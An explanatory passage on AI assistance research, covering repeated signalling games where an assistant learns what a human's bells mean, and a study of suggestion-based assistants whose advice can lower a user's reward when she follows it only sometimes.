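In the repeated games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the assistant can learn from past rewards what the human's actions mean, even though her preference may change between rounds. Suppose she can ring a red or a blue bell, and the assistant can bring a cup or a plate. If she keeps ringing the red bell when she wants a cup, the assistant will find that bringing cups after red earns more than bringing plates. It doesn't need to know what preferences she might have, or even that the bell is a signal.

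The proposed assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action. The human uses the preferences she has had so far to compute a good pair of policies, and starts playing her policy before the assistant has learned its own. This works if she rarely changes her code and the assistant adapts quickly when she does.

These requirements explain the shortfall of about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds mentioned in the first section, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The human changes her policy about 100 times, so each version lasts about 100 rounds, and learning it adds about √100 = 10 to the shortfall. If the players start with a shared table of translations, she can use it to announce each change. The assistant then doesn't have to learn by trial and error, so the shortfall is much smaller.

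A real person won't run an optimization algorithm before ringing a bell. She could follow the simpler advice to keep her signals consistent, but the theorem doesn't cover a person who does only that.

The 63 percent limit on what efficient algorithms can guarantee comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. Suppose she has many possible wishes but only three bells. The assistant can bring one of many trays, and each tray satisfies some of the wishes. Since each bell can call for only one tray, the players need the three trays that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the maximum coverage problem. A fast method is to pick, at each step, the tray that satisfies the most wishes not yet covered. After three picks, the chosen trays always satisfy at least 1 − (2/3)³ = 70 percent as many wishes as the best three. With more bells, this figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. If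 there are only a few trays to choose from, though, a computer could try every combination.

The guarantee also requires that preferences not react to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that with three possible preferences and two human actions, an opponent who picks each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can make the players score at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair, when a perfect round is worth 1. Ordinary changes of taste are unlikely to be so adversarial, but the guarantee still doesn't apply if the assistant's own behaviour changes what she wants.

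### Good advice that leaves people worse off

An assistant that knows exactly what counts as success can still lower a user's reward if it misjudges what she will do with its help. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) studies an assistant that can only make suggestions. The user follows each suggestion with probability α and otherwise acts as she would have without it.

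In one example, a human first chooses between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one. If she takes the risky option, she then chooses between an action worth 1 and one worth −1. Without help, she always takes the safe option and gets 0.5. If she did face the second choice, she would pick at random.

The best plan for the task is to take the risk and then choose the action worth 1. If the assistant suggests this, its advice has the following effect:

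- She plays safe with probability 1 − α and gets 0.5.
- She takes the risk with probability α. She then chooses correctly with probability α + (1 − α)/2, so the second choice is worth α on average.
- Her expected reward is therefore (1 − α)/2 + α².

At α = 0.8 this is 0.74, so the advice helps. At α = 0.4 it is 0.46, less than the 0.5 she gets alone, because the assistant's advice leads her into a situation that is good only if she also follows its next piece of advice. Advice of this kind beats no help only if she follows it more than half the time.

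The assistant should plan for the actions the user is likely to take. If α is below 0.5, it should recommend the safe option. Dieckow and Murena prove that the best suggestions for a known user never leave her worse off than she would be alone. When the assistant doesn't know the user, it can start with a belief about how often she accepts advice and what she does otherwise, and update it by Bayes' rule after each action.

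In one test, simulated users walked across a grid to a target and were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. An assistant that took the user's behavior into account when planning earned more reward than one that suggested the best route, especially when the user seldom took advice. The most harmful error was greatly overestimating how often the user would take advice. When users followed at most 30 percent of suggestions, an assistant that learned about them as it went did as well as one given that information from the start. In another test, each suggestion made users less willing to listen, and the assistant learned to save its advice for when it mattered most.

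No real people took part in the experiments, and the reward depended only on reaching the target and the number of steps. A user who went out of her way to pass a landmark therefore lost reward. If she enjoyed the view, an assistant that steered her away from the detour would score higher while giving her less of what she wanted.
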